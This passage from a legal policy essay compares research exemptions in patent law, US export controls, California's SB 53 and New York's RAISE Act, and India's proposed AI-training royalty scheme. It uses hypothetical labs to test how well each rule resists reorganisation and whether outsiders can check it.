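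When John Walsh and colleagues surveyed American biomedical academics a few years after the ruling, none had abandoned a project because of somebody else's patent. This suggests that some critics, whose views Weschler reported in the *New York University Law Review*, exaggerated the risk that research would move to countries with less strict patent laws. Patent owners seldom sue universities, which have few product sales to claim a share of. But scientists have no legal right to this tolerance, and a hybrid lab with a successful product could not count on it.

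A federal statute lets a drug company use a patented compound to gather information for the regulator, even if the company hopes to sell a competing drug. In 2005 the Supreme Court applied this exemption to early laboratory studies as well. A company developing a product can therefore have more protection from patent claims than a physicist with no product to sell.

### Experimenting on an invention or with it

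In most European countries, the patent exemption depends instead on what the scientist is studying. German and British patent law, and the agreement that established Europe's Unified Patent Court, exempt experiments that relate to the subject matter of the invention. Judges ask whether the scientist is studying the invention or using it as a tool to study something else. A physicist may build a patented laser without a licence to test whether it works as its inventor described, but she needs a licence to use it to examine proteins.

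Who employs the scientist and whether she hopes to profit matter much less. In the 1990s Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed clinical trials that sought new knowledge about patented drugs, even though the companies running the trials had commercial aims.

Google has held an American patent since 2016 on dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a neural network. If C faced a similar patent in Germany, its scientists could experiment to learn why the method works, but C would need a licence to train its paid model that way. Having N run the training would not remove the need for a licence, because the use would be the same.

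The distinction between research on an invention and research with it is harder to apply when one experiment does both. A team that adapts a patented training method to medical scans learns about the method and also gets a useful scanner program. Belgium avoids this difficulty by exempting scientific work done on *or with* an invention. That protects researchers who need patented tools, but it again requires deciding what counts as scientific.

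Borrowing the European rule for copyright would exclude much good machine learning research, because the rule separates studying works from using them as material. A historian who mines newspapers to see when a word changed meaning is studying the newspapers, while a company that trains a chatbot on them is using them as material. A judge could often see the difference without reading anyone's emails. But C's study of why models memorise some sentences would probably not qualify, because it studies the model and uses the newspaper articles as tools.

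### The intention to publish

American export controls restrict sending certain software and technical knowledge abroad, or sharing them with foreign nationals inside the United States. Applied strictly, they could require a licence for a conversation between a professor and a foreign student. The regulations therefore exclude fundamental research.

Section 734.8 of the US export rules, administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security, excludes technology and software that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The research must be in science, engineering or mathematics, in an area where results are ordinarily published and shared. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons, although a sponsor may still check a paper for its own confidential information or delay it briefly to protect a patent. According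 to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, rejection by a journal does not affect the exclusion.

The regulations used to give more weight to the institution. In an older version of the Code of Federal Regulations, research at an accredited American university normally counted as fundamental. A company's research counted only to the extent that its scientists were free to publish. Officials treated research at any other private body as corporate, so an independent nonprofit like N would have had to meet the same condition. The current text, which dates from June 2016, makes freedom to publish the main condition for everyone.

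A company that publishes its research can therefore face fewer restrictions than a nonprofit that does not. If C's scientists are free to publish their memorisation study, its results are outside the regulations, although C is a business. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 and withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. A decision to restrict a result brings it under the regulations if they cover that kind of item. The largest version's weights would have been outside the regulations again from that November, when OpenAI published them. Whether an item subject to the regulations needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will receive it.

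The exclusion also applies to each result separately, so a company cannot exempt a whole project by publishing a paper with as little detail as OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

A regulator can read the sponsor's contract to see whether anyone accepted restrictions on the research, which is firmer evidence than a declared intention. Berkeley Lab's guide *Fundamental Research Exclusion* tells staff to accept no limits on publication or on the nationality of the research team. Anyone can later check whether the results were published.

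More seriously, the exclusion favours releasing things that might be better kept private. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that controlled the export of some advanced model weights but left developers free to publish open ones. Its reason, quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, was that the benefits "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". But developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A lab that kept its weights private out of caution would have faced more rules than one that published them carelessly. BIS never enforced the 2025 rule and removed its classification for model weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

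Officials can still use export law against a particular model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew them for everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model online counts as exporting it, and suggests that a related exclusion for published software might have helped Anthropic. That seems optimistic, since the essay notes that users never see the weights. The department dropped the requirement on 30 June. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers had objected that the ban hampered defensive work (Cyber Security News, 2026). The exclusion for fundamental research would not have given them access, because it covers what researchers produce, not controlled technology they receive to do the work.

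A similar copyright exception could require C to publish everything it learns from the photographs, including the weights. C would probably reject that condition for its paid model. If C accepted it, the photographer might not be much happier, because she would then be competing with a free model.

### Duties set by computing power and revenue

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, aim mainly at catastrophic risks. The definitions in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* are almost identical. A frontier developer is a person who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer is *large* if it and its affiliates had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous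 calendar year.

In California, every frontier developer has to publish basic information when it releases a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents. Only the large ones must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. Only they face penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. Neither state makes an exception for a model kept inside the lab for science, so C could not avoid these duties by calling its stronger model a research tool.

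A threshold based on computing power exempts most researchers without the law having to define research. An H100 chip running at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second would need almost 70 million hours to reach the threshold, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Few university groups can afford that. C's own scientists can also run small experiments without triggering duties for those models, however rich C is.

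The New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* nonetheless exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, but only to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing for research. N would not qualify because it is an independent nonprofit, and a university that sold access to a model could not use the exemption for its sales.

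SB 53 has no such exemption, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists this among the differences between the two laws. The omission could matter because the revenue test counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI. Stanford receives several billion dollars a year from sources such as tuition, grants and its endowment. If it trained one model above the threshold, it would probably become a large frontier developer immediately, even if it never made money from the model.

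By contrast, a start-up could train an extremely capable model and remain outside the stricter category because it has no sales. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million during the bill's passage, one of several changes made to answer opponents, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

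The two laws handle linked bodies better than EU copyright law does. Both define an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. N and C must therefore add their revenues together, whichever owns the other. A company that sponsors N would not count as an affiliate unless it also controlled N.

The affiliate rule covers revenue but not computing power. Suppose N trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and C trains it further with 4 × 10²⁵. The total exceeds the threshold, so the result is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and neither N nor C has done so alone. A Californian judge might still reject this workaround, because SB 53 calls for a liberal interpretation that serves its purposes. New York's law is clearer, because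 its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert".

A lab might also hand over a finished model. An earlier version of New York's bill, in the New York State Senate's records, would have transferred the developer's duties to anyone who acquired full rights to a model, but the definitions New York enacted contain no such rule. Instead, the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* requires a large developer to update its filing with the state when ownership of the model changes. If the developer is privately held, it must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. These disclosures would help officials trace the links between a charity and a company.

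Outsiders can estimate a company's revenue, but they can seldom confirm how much computing it used. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists "external verifiability" among the things the department must consider.

A developer's size is a reasonable guide to whether it can build a dangerous model and afford the paperwork, but a poor guide to whether it has copied someone's photographs, because a volunteer can do that with ten computers.

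### Free copying and later payment

The general exceptions for text and data mining let companies copy without paying. In India, a government committee formed in April 2025 instead proposed a compulsory licence covering all training on lawfully accessed works. *Generative AI copyright licensing* (2025), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, explains that owners could not opt out and that developers would owe royalties only once they commercialised their models. N could build and study a dataset without paying, and the photographer would be paid only after somebody commercialised the results.

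A central body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the royalties. According to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, they would be linked to revenue and could apply retrospectively. The committee's paper includes dissenting views.

The proposal has stalled. The committee finished its first paper in December 2025 and expected to produce a second, on works made by AI, within two months. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the second paper was still unfinished in October 2026. Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court issued the first Indian ruling on whether training a language model infringes copyright, in a case the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the result a narrow escape for OpenAI.

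In 2023 the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben proposed a levy on the output of generative AI, partly to avoid legal burdens on training for research. Australia's government is considering statutory licences, among other options. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents creators and copyright businesses, told the prime minister in November that such schemes would pay creators a tiny fraction of what their work is worth and end the market for voluntary licences. The second objection is plausible because few developers would negotiate for permission they already had.

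Unlike most research exemptions, later payment makes data laundering largely pointless, because C would owe royalties on its sales even if N had done all the copying. A levy on sales in India could also cover a model trained abroad, which ordinary copyright law often cannot.

The legislature would have to define commercialisation carefully. C's free model, for example, earns money only indirectly. A bank that trained a model for its own traders might profit a great deal without selling it to anyone. If N trained the model while C sold the service, N would owe nothing under a royalty based on the developer's own revenue. Counting affiliates' revenue together, as California does, would deal with the last case.

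Dividing the money is harder than collecting it. Storyboard18's *DPIIT releases working paper on copyright and AI, proposes hybrid licensing model* reports that the committee thought a traditional statutory licence would be unworkable because it would be hard to identify and pay millions of owners. The proposed collecting body would face much the same problem.

Suppose C earned $1 billion and paid 1% of it in royalties. If that $10 million were split equally among the 5.5 billion image-text pairs in a dataset the size of Re-LAION-5B, the payment per picture would be under a fifth of a cent, less than the cost of the bank transfer.

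A fairer division would depend on how much each picture contributed. The obvious measure, training the model with and without a picture and comparing the results, would make every picture look nearly worthless because removing one from billions changes almost nothing, even though the model could not exist without the pictures as a whole. An original and a close copy would also each look worthless because the model could learn the same thing from the other.

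The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids the first problem. It adds the pictures one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the improvement each one brings, so the shares add up to the whole gain. Calculating them exactly means training a model on every possible combination of pictures, which is over a million models for 20 pictures. Researchers have quicker ways to estimate a work's influence, but the estimates depend on the method and on what counts as an improvement. A collecting body would probably use a cruder method, such as paying by category of work, and the photographer's payment would have little to do with her own pictures.

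The table compares the tests from the point of view of an outsider, a lab that would like to avoid them, and a scientist.

| Test | Can an outsider check it? | Can a lab get round it by reorganising? | Does it burden real research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American experimental use | Usually, because almost every laboratory fails | No | Heavily in law, less in practice |
| Experimenting on the invention, not with it | Partly, since the patent is public but laboratory records are not | No | Yes, for scientists who need patented tools |
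| Intention to publish | Partly at first, and better once publication is due | No, it would have to publish more | Yes, where scientists have good reasons for secrecy |
| Computing power and revenue | Revenue often, computing power rarely | Possibly in California, by splitting the training | Very little, unless a university trains a frontier model |
| Payment on commercialisation | Sales often, each work's contribution hardly at all | Yes, if affiliates' revenue does not count | Very little before anyone sells a product |
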